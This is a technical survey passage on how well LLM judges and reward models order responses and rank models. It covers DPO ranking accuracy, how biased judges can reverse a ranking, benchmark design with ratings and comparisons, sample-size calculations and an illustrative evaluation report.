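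RewardBench scores such models by reward accuracy, which compares the changes in probability. By this measure, the same pair is correct. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also defines accuracy by these changes, with half credit for ties. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because a chatbot generates text from π, not from the ratio π/π_ref. But a developer who uses the ratio to judge other responses needs to know the reward accuracy.

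Chen and colleagues calculate how far training has to go to reverse a wrong order. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model was to write the worse response. The chatbot orders the pair correctly only if its loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc) or lower. Every pair starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, the required losses are:

| c | Initial advantage of the worse response | Loss needed to reverse the order |
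|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 0.64 |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.31 |
| 30 | 10 trillion times | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 |

Ratios this large are normal for whole responses. If two responses differ only by 50 extra tokens in the better one, each with a probability of 37%, c is about 50.

They also trained three models with DPO and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. For Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. It mostly increased the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. *FocalPO* (2025) builds on this finding by concentrating training on correctly ordered pairs instead of trying to fix the others.

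Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share α of people prefer the better response, perfect training multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that response rather than the worse one by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The order stays wrong if the reference model was more than about 58 times as likely to give the worse response.

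This limit explains only part of the low accuracy. For the four models in the table, Chen and colleagues estimate that perfect training would typically give a ranking accuracy between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and how length is treated. The measured accuracies are 19 to 59 percentage points lower. In their Pythia experiment, ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

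### Better ranking can come with worse writing

Chen and colleagues also compared Pythia's ranking accuracy with its win rate, using GPT-4 to judge 500 of its responses at various points in training. The two rose together early on, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving.

They suggest that pushing the margins too far can damage the writing ability a model learned before preference training. The DPO loss does little to prevent this. Multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor does not change the DPO loss, just as adding a constant to both scores does not change the reward model's loss. Both responses can therefore become less likely while the DPO loss falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that this happened on average across its test set.

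The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be worse. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an extreme case with three possible responses. People slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The reference model writes only A and B, so the training data never includes C. The probabilities below are invented.

| | A | B | C | A's odds against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
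| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.5 to 1 |
| After training | 9% | 1% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The DPO loss has improved and the order of A and B is still correct, but the chatbot now writes the worst response 90% of the time. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes one remedy, adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

The opposite combination, good writing with poor ranking, may arise because a chatbot can improve by imitating good responses without learning to compare them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred responses affects the trained model much more than the quality of the rejected ones. This is consistent with learning by imitation but doesn't prove it.

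### Ordering by likelihood since 2024

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) measured ranking accuracy for eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 RewardBench pairs, using the average log-probability per token.

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
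| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

These figures are well above the 53% to 54% that Chen and colleagues found with the same adjustment for length. But the newer models may be no better at ordering close pairs, because the two studies used different pairs as well as different models, and many RewardBench pairs have a clear winner. Accuracy was high on code and lower on safety, refusals and pairs designed to mislead.

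The largest base model scored 11 points higher than the smallest, whereas instruction tuning added about 4 points at most. Most of the ability to order pairs correctly therefore seems to come from the original training on text. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the reference model largely determines which pairs end up in the right order.

Li warns that common phrasing, length and formatting also affect likelihood, so it is not the same as preference. The reward model that He and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 94.3% accuracy on RewardBench, 17 points higher than the best Qwen model here. The two scores may not cover exactly the same pairs, but the gap is large enough that a developer who needs a judge should not rely on a chatbot's raw probabilities.

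## Can a judge that misorders single pairs still rank whole models correctly?

A judge that misorders single pairs can often still rank whole models correctly, because a ranking combines verdicts on many prompts, and mistakes that favour neither model mostly cancel out. If the mistakes tend to favour one model, adding more prompts doesn't remove that bias. A judge's accuracy on single pairs doesn't show whether its mistakes favour one model.

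### How mistakes cancel

Suppose models X and Y each answer 1,000 prompts, and X's response is better on 600 of them. A judge compares the two responses to each prompt and is right 60% of the time, whichever model wrote the better one. On average, the judge correctly picks X on 360 of those 600 prompts and wrongly picks X on 160 of the other 400, so X wins 520 to 480.

The judge has shrunk X's lead from 200 prompts to 40, but X is still ahead. If the judge's accuracy is a and X is better on a share w of the prompts, X's expected win rate is

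1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2),

which is above one half whenever a and w both are. Chance can still put Y ahead, because the number of wins varies around its average with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15. More prompts reduce this risk.

| X is better on | Expected wins for X in 1,000 | Chance of ranking X first, 1,000 prompts | Chance of ranking X first, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
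| 55% of prompts | 510 | 74% | 98% |
| 60% of prompts | 520 | 90% | over 99% |
| 70% of prompts | 540 | over 99% | over 99% |

Average ratings work the same way. A judge with a response-level error of s = 0.5 on a five-point scale orders only 53% of pairs correctly when the quality gap is 0.05 points. But over 1,000 prompts, the error in the difference between two models' averages has a standard deviation of 0.5√2/√1,000, or 0.022. If X's responses are 0.05 points better on average, the judge ranks X first 99% of the time.

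### How a bias reverses the ranking

Now suppose the judge favors Y's style, perhaps because Y uses more headings. It is right on only half of the prompts where X is better, but on three-quarters of those where Y is better.

| Judge | Right where X is better (600 prompts) | Right where Y is better (400 prompts) | Accuracy | Wins for X | Wins for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 360 | 240 | 60% | 520 | 480 |
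| Bias towards Y's style | 300 | 300 | 60% | 400 | 600 |

The accuracy is the same, but the ranking has reversed, and more prompts would only make the wrong result more certain. A much smaller bias would also reverse the expected order, because the unbiased judge puts X ahead by 40 prompts and moving 21 verdicts from X to Y would put Y ahead. For a judge with 90% accuracy, it would take 81 verdicts.

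Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. Under a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent judges, which is 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

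### Wrong scores in the right order

A judge can also give inaccurate scores to every model and still rank the models well. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and various judges marked each answer correct or incorrect. Agreement with people, corrected for chance and scaled so that 100 is perfect, was 87 for GPT-4 Turbo, 66 for the small open model Mistral 7B, and 64 for a program that checked whether the response contained a reference answer. Yet the rankings from Mistral 7B and the program had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as GPT-4 Turbo's.

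Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher who marks everyone down equally. Mistral 7B was more like a lenient one. By their estimate, it behaved as if it knew the right verdict for 70% of answers and marked 87% of the rest correct. A model whose true score is h would then get

0.70h + 0.30 × 0.87 = 0.70h + 0.26.

The judge raises a true score of 40% to 54% and one of 80% to 82%, but it preserves the order because it treats both models alike. Gemma 2B, another small judge, overrated some models and underrated others. The nine models also ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so these high correlations are weak evidence of how well the judges would rank models of nearly equal ability.

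When there are only two possible scores, a judge only has to treat all models alike to rank them correctly, but *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that this isn't enough with three or more. Suppose model X's responses all deserve a 2, while 60% of model Y's deserve a 3 and 40% deserve a 1, an average of 2.2. A judge gives a 3 to half of the responses that deserve a 2 and scores everything else correctly. X's average is now 2.5 and Y's is still 2.2, so the judge ranks X first even though it treats both models alike.

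### Rankings checked against correct answers

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) avoids unreliable human labels by using five benchmarks with known answers. Between 10 and 27 models answered each benchmark's questions in their own words. A judge compared two answers to the same question, without seeing the known answer, and chose the one it was more confident was right. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a ranking, which they compared with the ranking by accuracy.

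With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. The abstract gives this figure for all five, but the correlation was clearly lower on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Most of the judges knew few of the answers. The table compares their rankings with those from direct grading, where the judge marked each answer correct or incorrect on its own.

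| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Comparisons gave the better ranking for three of the four weak judges. Phi-4's direct grading failed because it marked most refusals to answer as wrong, which penalised models that admitted they didn't know. Gemma was the exception. It accepted 91% of attempted answers, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models, so its direct grades still ranked the models fairly well.

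Averaged over all five benchmarks, comparisons and ratings were about equally good for every judge except Phi-4. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a fixed number of calls to the judge. Comparisons were considerably better for less capable judges, and ratings were slightly better for strong ones.

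In about 58% of the pairs that Remeli and Hardt used, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the comparison. A ranking based only on these pairs still had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason is that some models, which tended to be the less accurate ones, kept repeating themselves after giving their answer. When the researchers added such repetition to one of two answers, its chance of winning fell from 65% to 29%. The repetition had no clear effect when only one answer was correct.

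A systematic preference can therefore improve a ranking if better models happen to have the feature it rewards. This advantage would disappear if the weaker models stopped repeating themselves. Correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly.

These benchmarks all have right answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended requests. The researchers also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring these models for one mathematics benchmark raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. But 41 models make 820 pairs, most of them well separated, so tau could stay high even if the judge ranked the closest models at random.

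### Human votes on open-ended tasks

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five judges on 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (Cohen's kappa) | Agreement with human ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
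| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Averaging helped the first two judges considerably. They often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost as people did. People clearly preferred one model in 23 pairs, and 25 verdicts from either judge reliably reproduced that preference in 22 of them. In eight of the 23 pairs, matching this reliability took 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples, of up to 100 verdicts, because it strongly favoured Anthropic's models, a bias that more verdicts would not correct.

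With only nine models, the ranking alone can't show whether a judge is biased or just made random errors. Han and Kim found that random errors could have produced any of the five tau values, so the evidence of bias comes from the judges' preferences for particular companies' models.

In that study, judges that agreed more with single votes also ranked the models better. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found three judges that had almost the same agreement with human votes but ranked the models differently. DSArena is a website where people submit a data-analysis task and vote between complete reports from two models. The judges voted on 500 of the pairs that people had voted on, which involved 12 models.

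| Judge | Agreement with human votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

All three correlations are low for judges that agree with people on two-thirds of pairs. Differences between what the judges and people prefer probably explain part of this. People chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges chose it 57% of the time on average. The judges chose the report whose author model had made more tool calls, such as running code, 68% of the time, compared with 61% for people. These preferences help some models and hurt others, so they don't cancel out.

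The small sample also matters, because 500 comparisons average only 83 per model. Judges with this accuracy and no bias would have a correlation of about 0.75, according to a rough estimate from the models' win rates. With 12 models, chance could easily explain a drop to 0.64, but 0.46 is harder to explain without bias.

### Mistakes on distant pairs do more damage

A ranking also depends on how far apart the misordered items are. Suppose models A to E are in order from best to worst, and a judge compares each of the ten pairs once and gets four wrong. It might reverse only neighbours (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E), or it might reverse four more distant pairs (A and E, A and D, B and E, B and D).

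| Model | Wins with no mistakes | Wins with mistakes on neighbours | Wins with mistakes on distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The judge's accuracy is 60% in both cases. When it misorders neighbours in the true ranking, two pairs of models tie, but no model ranks above a better one. Misordering models that are far apart puts D first and B last.

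Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If two items' hidden scores differ by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts also differ by Δ. A wrong verdict on a pair with Δ = 3 is therefore 15 times as strong as evidence against the true order as one with Δ = 0.2. Under the model, wrong verdicts on very close pairs are almost as likely as right ones.

In one set of simulations, all the judges agreed with 60% of human verdicts and differed only in where their disagreements fell. The more disagreements fell on pairs far apart in quality, the worse the ranking of models became, even though fewer then fell on pairs close in quality. Where they fell mattered less when the judges agreed with humans more often. Real judges usually make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which harms the ranking less.

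Brocai and Becker also tested six small judges on two sets of 200 texts: the reading passages ranked by teachers and a set of student essays. For each of the 12 combinations, they measured how often the judge picked the same text after the order was swapped, and how well its ranking matched the human one. Consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated with ranking quality at 0.897. The correlations for consistency on all pairs (0.559) and on the closest quarter (0.245) were not statistically significant.

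On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B picked the same text in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had nearly the same correlation with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma was consistent on only 46% of distant pairs, but that was enough to produce a rough ranking.

Twelve combinations are too few to rule out a moderate effect of overall consistency, and they aren't fully independent because each judge appears twice. Both sets of texts come from education, and the judges are small models. Each item is also a single text, whereas a ranking of language models averages over many responses from each model.

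### Should a developer test a judge on close pairs?

Landesberg advises testing judges on responses of similar quality, because easy pairs make a judge look better than it is. Brocai and Becker argue that close pairs are the least informative about how well a judge ranks. These positions mostly apply to different uses of a judge. In best-of-n selection, the candidates are often close and the system has to choose one for each prompt, so a mistake on one prompt can't cancel a mistake on another. When a developer ranks models of very different ability, many mistakes on close pairs can cancel, and a judge that handles distant pairs well may be good enough. Landesberg considers bias the main risk in this second use.

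The advice does conflict when the leading models are nearly equal. Even then, their responses to a particular prompt can differ greatly in quality. Suppose models X and Y answer the same 1,000 prompts. On 200 prompts, one response is clearly better; X wins 110 of these and Y wins 90. On the other 800, the responses are close, and each model is slightly better on 400. X should win by 510 to 490.

A judge that gets every clear case right and guesses on the close ones would, on average, give that result. If the same judge instead picks Y on 55% of the close prompts because of Y's style, regardless of quality, Y wins by 530 to 470. Testing the judge on clear cases wouldn't reveal this bias. Measuring its accuracy on close cases wouldn't either, because it and the guessing judge are both right half the time. To detect the bias, the developer has to check which model the mistakes favour.

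The problem is common because developers often compare several versions of one model. Gao and colleagues found that automatic rankings matched human ones much less well when the models had similar performance. They measured this by calculating Kendall's tau using only pairs of models whose human ratings were close but reliably different. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and when the leading models being ranked are nearly equal.

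## How should a benchmark measure both abilities?

A benchmark can measure both abilities with one dataset if it has several responses to each prompt and several people both rate and compare those responses. The calculations then have to separate the order of responses within a prompt from differences between prompts. Existing benchmarks each do part of this.

### Which responses and labels to collect

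The Infinity-Chat dataset (Jiang and colleagues) comes closest to measuring both abilities because people rated and compared responses to the same prompts. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. It has four versions of each answer that differ only in the position of the advertisement, and people compared all six pairs. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains responses from 14 language models to more than 3,000 real prompts, and GPT-4 rated each response on a five-point scale. LongJudgeBench (Chen and colleagues) combines six datasets of long texts, such as research reports, averaging over 9,000 tokens.

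| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | Ratings | Comparisons | People per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat | 15 | by people | by people, 10 pairs per prompt | 25 |
| LLMAdBench | 4 | none | by people, all 6 pairs | 1 |
| RMB | several | by GPT-4 | derived from the ratings | none, apart from a check on 200 pairs |
| LongJudgeBench | 1 to 16 | by people, in some datasets | by people, in other datasets | 2 to 8 |

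A benchmark needs both kinds of label because people's ratings and comparisons often conflict. RMB can't be used to find these conflicts, since its pairs come from the ratings. When Zhou and colleagues had people compare a sample of the pairs, GPT-4's order matched theirs on 75% of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs. A judge that scores 84% on RMB's helpfulness pairs, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, may therefore agree with GPT-4 more often than with people.

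A second group should also rate some of the responses, to show how much people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues did not have this control.

How well a benchmark can measure disagreement depends on how many annotators judge each pair. LLMAdBench has 18,576 human judgments, or one per question for each pair. When Ai and colleagues split the data into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same overall preferences among the four positions (a reliability of about 0.97). This is good evidence about average preferences, but, as they point out, it doesn't set a ceiling for a judge's accuracy on single pairs.

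Two labels per pair give a rough ceiling on how often a judge can match a person's label. If two people agree on 70% of pairs, a judge that always gave the majority view would match one person's label on between 70% and 82% of them. The lower figure applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Narrowing the range requires more labels per pair, but only for a random subset of pairs.

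Benchmarks also differ in which quality gaps they keep. RMB drops pairs whose ratings differ by 2.5 points or more and balances the remaining gaps. LongJudgeBench instead drops close pairs from its creative-writing set. Annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair was kept only if the scores differed by at least one point and two of three annotators agreed on the winner. The same judge would probably look better on a benchmark that drops close pairs. Publishing the gap for every pair lets readers see this effect and recompute accuracy for the gaps they expect in practice. Ideally, the people whose ratings define the gap are different from those who pick the winner, because otherwise one person's mistake can affect both.

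Obvious failures should have their own row in the results. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found that at least a quarter of the captions in every evaluation set it examined had the lowest human score, and most of these were obvious mismatches with the image. It therefore reports Kendall's tau with and without the lowest-scored captions.

The same audit covers a problem for judges trained on human labels. Some test samples also appear in the training data, because the collections it examined grew out of one another and share source images. The audit tests the effect by training each metric twice, with and without the duplicates. If the extra data improves results only on the duplicated test samples, the metric has probably memorised them. Ai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping all comparisons from one conversation together, in either the training data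 or the test data.

### Why order needs grouping by prompt

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) introduced three sentinel metrics in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. One uses only the source text, one only a reference translation, and one only the translation being scored (DiIanni and Deutsch later tested the first two). They entered all three in the Chinese–English part of a 2023 contest and ranked all the metrics by their Pearson correlation with human ratings, computed without grouping.

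| Metric | Rank, all translations together (of 24) | Rank, grouped by translation system (of 24) | Rank, grouped by source text (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel with only the source | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Sentinel with only the reference | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Sentinel with only the translation | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| COMET, a standard baseline | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

(Metrics share a rank if they don't differ significantly.)

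Without grouping, a metric that never saw the translation beat GEMBA-MQM, which tied for best when only translations of the same text were compared. Perrella and colleagues explain this by imagining a metric that marks a translation down just for containing many names. Texts with many names may be harder to translate, so the metric's scores would correlate with quality across texts. But translations of one text all contain about the same names, so the penalty doesn't help choose between them. Perrella and colleagues suggest that metrics trained on human ratings learn such patterns. GEMBA-MQM had no such training. Grouping by translation system doesn't solve the problem, because one system's translations still come from different texts.

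Perrella and colleagues accept that only the ungrouped correlation tests whether a metric can distinguish good translations from bad ones regardless of the source. A developer who applies one pass mark to every prompt needs that ability. A benchmark should therefore publish both correlations and the results of a control that predicts ratings from the prompt alone. If a judge's ungrouped correlation is barely higher than the control's, the judge may have learned little about the responses.

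One of the two ways to compute the grouped figure is to calculate Spearman's and Kendall's correlations within each prompt and then average each across prompts, as Chen and colleagues do. This removes differences between prompts, but it is noisy when each prompt has few responses. With two responses, each correlation is +1, −1 or undefined. With four, a trivial difference can decide the result, for example if people gave three responses full marks and took a fraction of a point off the fourth.

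DiIanni and Deutsch instead put the differences from all prompts into one correlation. The choice matters in practice, since one metric in their data ranked 19th of 26 with averaging and 8th with their method. For n responses to one prompt,

Σ (jᵢ − jₖ)(hᵢ − hₖ) = n Σ (jᵢ − j̄)(hᵢ − h̄),

where the left side adds up all pairs of responses, and the right side adds up each response's deviations from the prompt's averages. If every prompt has the same number of responses, their correlation is therefore identical to the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg uses.

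They also tested the method by entering new human ratings in a contest as if they came from metrics. On English–German translations, two rounds of these ratings came first and second under the correlation, but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy with credit for matching ties. We would expect people to agree with other people better than metrics do, so this result favours the correlation. But a single extreme score can distort the correlation, so the average of the per-prompt Kendall correlations is a useful check.

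### Which number to put first

LongJudgeBench illustrates why one number isn't enough, even if a benchmark measures only how well judges order responses. On the same four tests, Qwen3-Max with reference material averaged 68% accuracy and a Spearman correlation of 0.55, while Qwen3-32B with a scoring guide averaged 58% accuracy but a slightly higher correlation of 0.56.

Ties probably explain much of the gap between correlation and accuracy, because LongJudgeBench counts a judge's tie as wrong unless people also tied the pair. When judging the structure of scientific surveys, Qwen3-32B had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which would mean 83% accuracy if there were no ties, but its accuracy was 60%. Publishing the tie rate would show how much of the gap comes from ties.

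None of LongJudgeBench's measures would detect a judge that scores every report too high by the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe two reports that Qwen3-Max scored 9.26 and 8.85, while people gave them 5.87 and 5.37. If the judge added a fixed error of that size to every score, its accuracy and both correlations would not change.

The headline figure should match the way developers will use the judge:

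| Use | Headline figure | Supporting figures |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering single responses | Share of unacceptable responses that the judge passes | Share of acceptable responses it rejects, mean absolute error |
| Choosing among responses | Recovery | Within-prompt correlation, tie rate, accuracy by quality gap |
| Ranking whole models | Agreement with the human ranking | The judge's average error for each model |

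Landesberg lists pooled correlation, within-prompt correlation, recovery and top-1 accuracy as the minimum set of measures. These suit best-of-n selection, but a developer who filters responses also needs a measure of absolute error.

Pairwise accuracy is less suitable as the main score when a judge has to pick the best of several responses. The RMB benchmark also tests whether a reward model ranks the best response above every other response in a list. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reward model InternLM2-20B both had 76.3% accuracy on helpfulness pairs, but Gemini passed 53.6% of the lists and InternLM2-20B passed 58.5%. Zhou and colleagues also found that list results predicted reward models' performance in best-of-n selection better than pairwise results did.

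For rankings, Ai and colleagues report accuracy on single comparisons separately from the overall order of the four positions. They estimate the order with a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and position bias. They note that a judge can do reasonably well on single comparisons and still favour different positions than people do. A benchmark for ranking models also needs to report single-comparison accuracy and overall order separately, and it should include some models of nearly equal quality if developers will compare such models.

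All of these figures are easier to interpret if the benchmark also calculates them for one more person, using that person's labels in place of the judge's.

### How many prompts are enough?

Pairs from one prompt share responses, so they contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. Consider a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality and never tie. From the standard formula for the variance of Kendall's tau, the pairs among n responses are worth

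9n(n − 1) / (2(2n + 5))

independent ones. That is 4.2 for the six pairs among four responses, and 29 for the 120 pairs among sixteen. One dataset in LongJudgeBench has 16 documents for each of 40 tasks. These make 4,800 pairs, but for such a judge they are worth only about 1,170. They are worth even less if a judge is much better on some tasks than on others.

The remedy is to resample whole prompts. Landesberg drew prompts at random with replacement, kept all the responses to each one, recalculated the results and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the margin of error. For accuracy on untied pairs, the margin was 1.3 points either way. Treating the pairs as independent would have given a margin of about 1 point and a variance just over half as large.

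Suppose a developer wants to show that a judge with 65% accuracy is better than one with 60%. If both judge the same pairs, the number of independent pairs needed is

N = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy (0.05) and D is the share of pairs on which exactly one judge is right. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

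| Design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Different prompts for each judge, one pair per prompt | 1,470 per judge |
| Same prompts for both judges, one pair per prompt, D = 0.25 | 780 |
| Same prompts for both judges, six pairs per prompt, D = 0.25, variance doubled | 260 |

Comparing two judges on the same prompts roughly halves the number of prompts needed, and using four responses per prompt cuts it by another two-thirds. Measuring accuracy by quality gap takes more data, because each range of gaps requires about 370 independent pairs for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Infinity-Chat has 31,250 labels, but its 50 prompts and 500 pairs are too few for either purpose.

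Ranking models is a different problem because the number of comparisons needed depends on how close the models are. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) collects human judgments one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Each model in a pair has an evidence score that starts at 1. A win multiplies the score by a number above 1, and a loss multiplies it by a number below 1. The procedure declares a winner when either score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model below 5%.

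With randomly chosen prompts, their formula implies that about 23 judgments are needed if people prefer one model 75% of the time, 150 at 60%, 600 at 55% and 3,700 at 52%. A fixed number of comparisons per pair of models is therefore too many for some pairs and too few for others.

They further reduced the number of judgments by using a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare and a language model to predict which prompts would produce a clear preference. On three datasets, this method needed between 7% and 22% of the available judgments. For 46 models from Chatbot Arena, the resulting ranking agreed with 61.0% of human preferences, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking based on all the data. Choosing prompts this way helped only modestly, beating random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials.

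This method suits a leaderboard better than a test of judges. Prompts that produce clear preferences are likely to be easy for a judge too, so its score on them would overstate its overall accuracy unless the benchmark corrected for how the prompts were selected.

If users disagree, the benchmark also needs the same person to repeat some comparisons. Aiyer and Shao show that detecting a difference in average utility half as large takes about four times as many people and tasks, but few extra repeats. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average. Most of a limited budget should therefore go to new people and prompts.

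### Costs and the case for a simpler benchmark

Infinity-Chat has 625 labels per prompt. Suppose a benchmark instead had four responses per prompt, with three people rating each response and three comparing each pair. It would need 30 labels per prompt, so the same total number of labels would cover about 1,040 prompts instead of 50. A reasonable compromise is to have three people label every prompt and a larger panel label a small random subset.

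At 30 labels per prompt, 300 prompts need 9,000 labels. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 in total to have 640 documents scored by two people each, or at most $1.77 per score. At that price, 9,000 labels would cost about $16,000. Expert work can cost far more. Eight graduate students received about 58,000 yuan in total for comparing medical reviews. If this paid only for the 90 comparisons in LongJudgeBench, each judgment cost about 81 yuan and took 48 minutes, and 9,000 judgments would cost about 725,000 yuan.

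A simpler benchmark can make sense when a judge has only one use. A developer who only filters responses learns more from 1,200 prompts with one rated response each than from 300 prompts with four each. A developer who chooses among solutions to mathematics problems can check the answers automatically and may not need human labels. Simple measures may also be enough to choose between judges. In Landesberg's test of five judges, the same judge ranked first on both pooled and within-prompt correlation.

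Other developers often reuse a public benchmark in ways its designers didn't plan for. The smallest design that can show whether a judge matches human ratings but misranks pairs has two responses per prompt, both rated by the same people. It gives absolute error, both correlations, the tie rate and the order implied by the ratings. It can't show whether people would choose differently when comparing the responses directly, which is the main reason to pay for both ratings and direct comparisons.

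### An example report

Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark has 300 prompts, each answered once by four models. The reference rating for each response is the average of three people's ratings from 1 to 10. Three people also compare each pair of responses to the same prompt, with no ties allowed, and the majority choice is the reference order. The judge rates each response separately in whole numbers. One more person both rates and compares the responses, and a control predicts each rating from the prompt alone. People rated 13% of the responses below 5, the planned pass mark.

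| Measure | Judge | One more person | Prompt-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pass or fail verdicts that match | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| Unacceptable responses passed | 42% | 33% | 74% |
| Pooled correlation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Tie rate | 35% | ties not allowed | 100% |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties half right | 56% (53–59%) | 70% (67–73%) | 50% |
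| Accuracy, gap under 0.5 (610 pairs) | 51% | 56% | 50% |
| Accuracy, gap 0.5 to 1.5 (850 pairs) | 56% | 73% | 50% |
| Accuracy, gap over 1.5 (340 pairs) | 64% | 87% | 50% |
| Recovery, best of four | 22% | 54% | 0% |

This judge does as well as a person on the usual checks of ratings, with a slightly lower average error and nearly the same pooled correlation. But it is only a little better than guessing on pairs, and the person's results show that the labels aren't the cause.

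Someone filtering responses could use this judge, but not with a pass mark of 5. Its 89% match with human decisions means little, because passing every response would match 87%. The judge passes 42% of the responses that people would reject. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, raising the pass mark to 6 would reduce this to about 15%, but the share of acceptable responses it rejects would rise from about 6% to 20%. Whether the higher pass mark is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad response can do.

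This judge is a poor choice for picking the best of four responses because it recovers only 22% of the possible gain. Ties aren't the main reason, since its accuracy on untied pairs is 59% and breaking every tie equally well would add only three points. It might do better comparing responses directly, but the developer would have to test that separately.

Someone ranking the four models needs their averages, which the table doesn't include. Suppose people's average ratings for models W, X, Y and Z are 7.4, 7.1, 6.9 and 6.6, and the judge's are 7.3, 7.0, 7.4 and 6.6. The judge ranks Y first, but people rank it third. With 300 prompts, chance is very unlikely to explain this. The judge probably gives higher scores for something about Y's style, so more prompts would not help. Gao and colleagues' method could remove this bias by combining the judge's scores with human ratings. But if the judge's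 score differences have a correlation of only about 0.25 with people's, the method would reduce the human work by just 6%.
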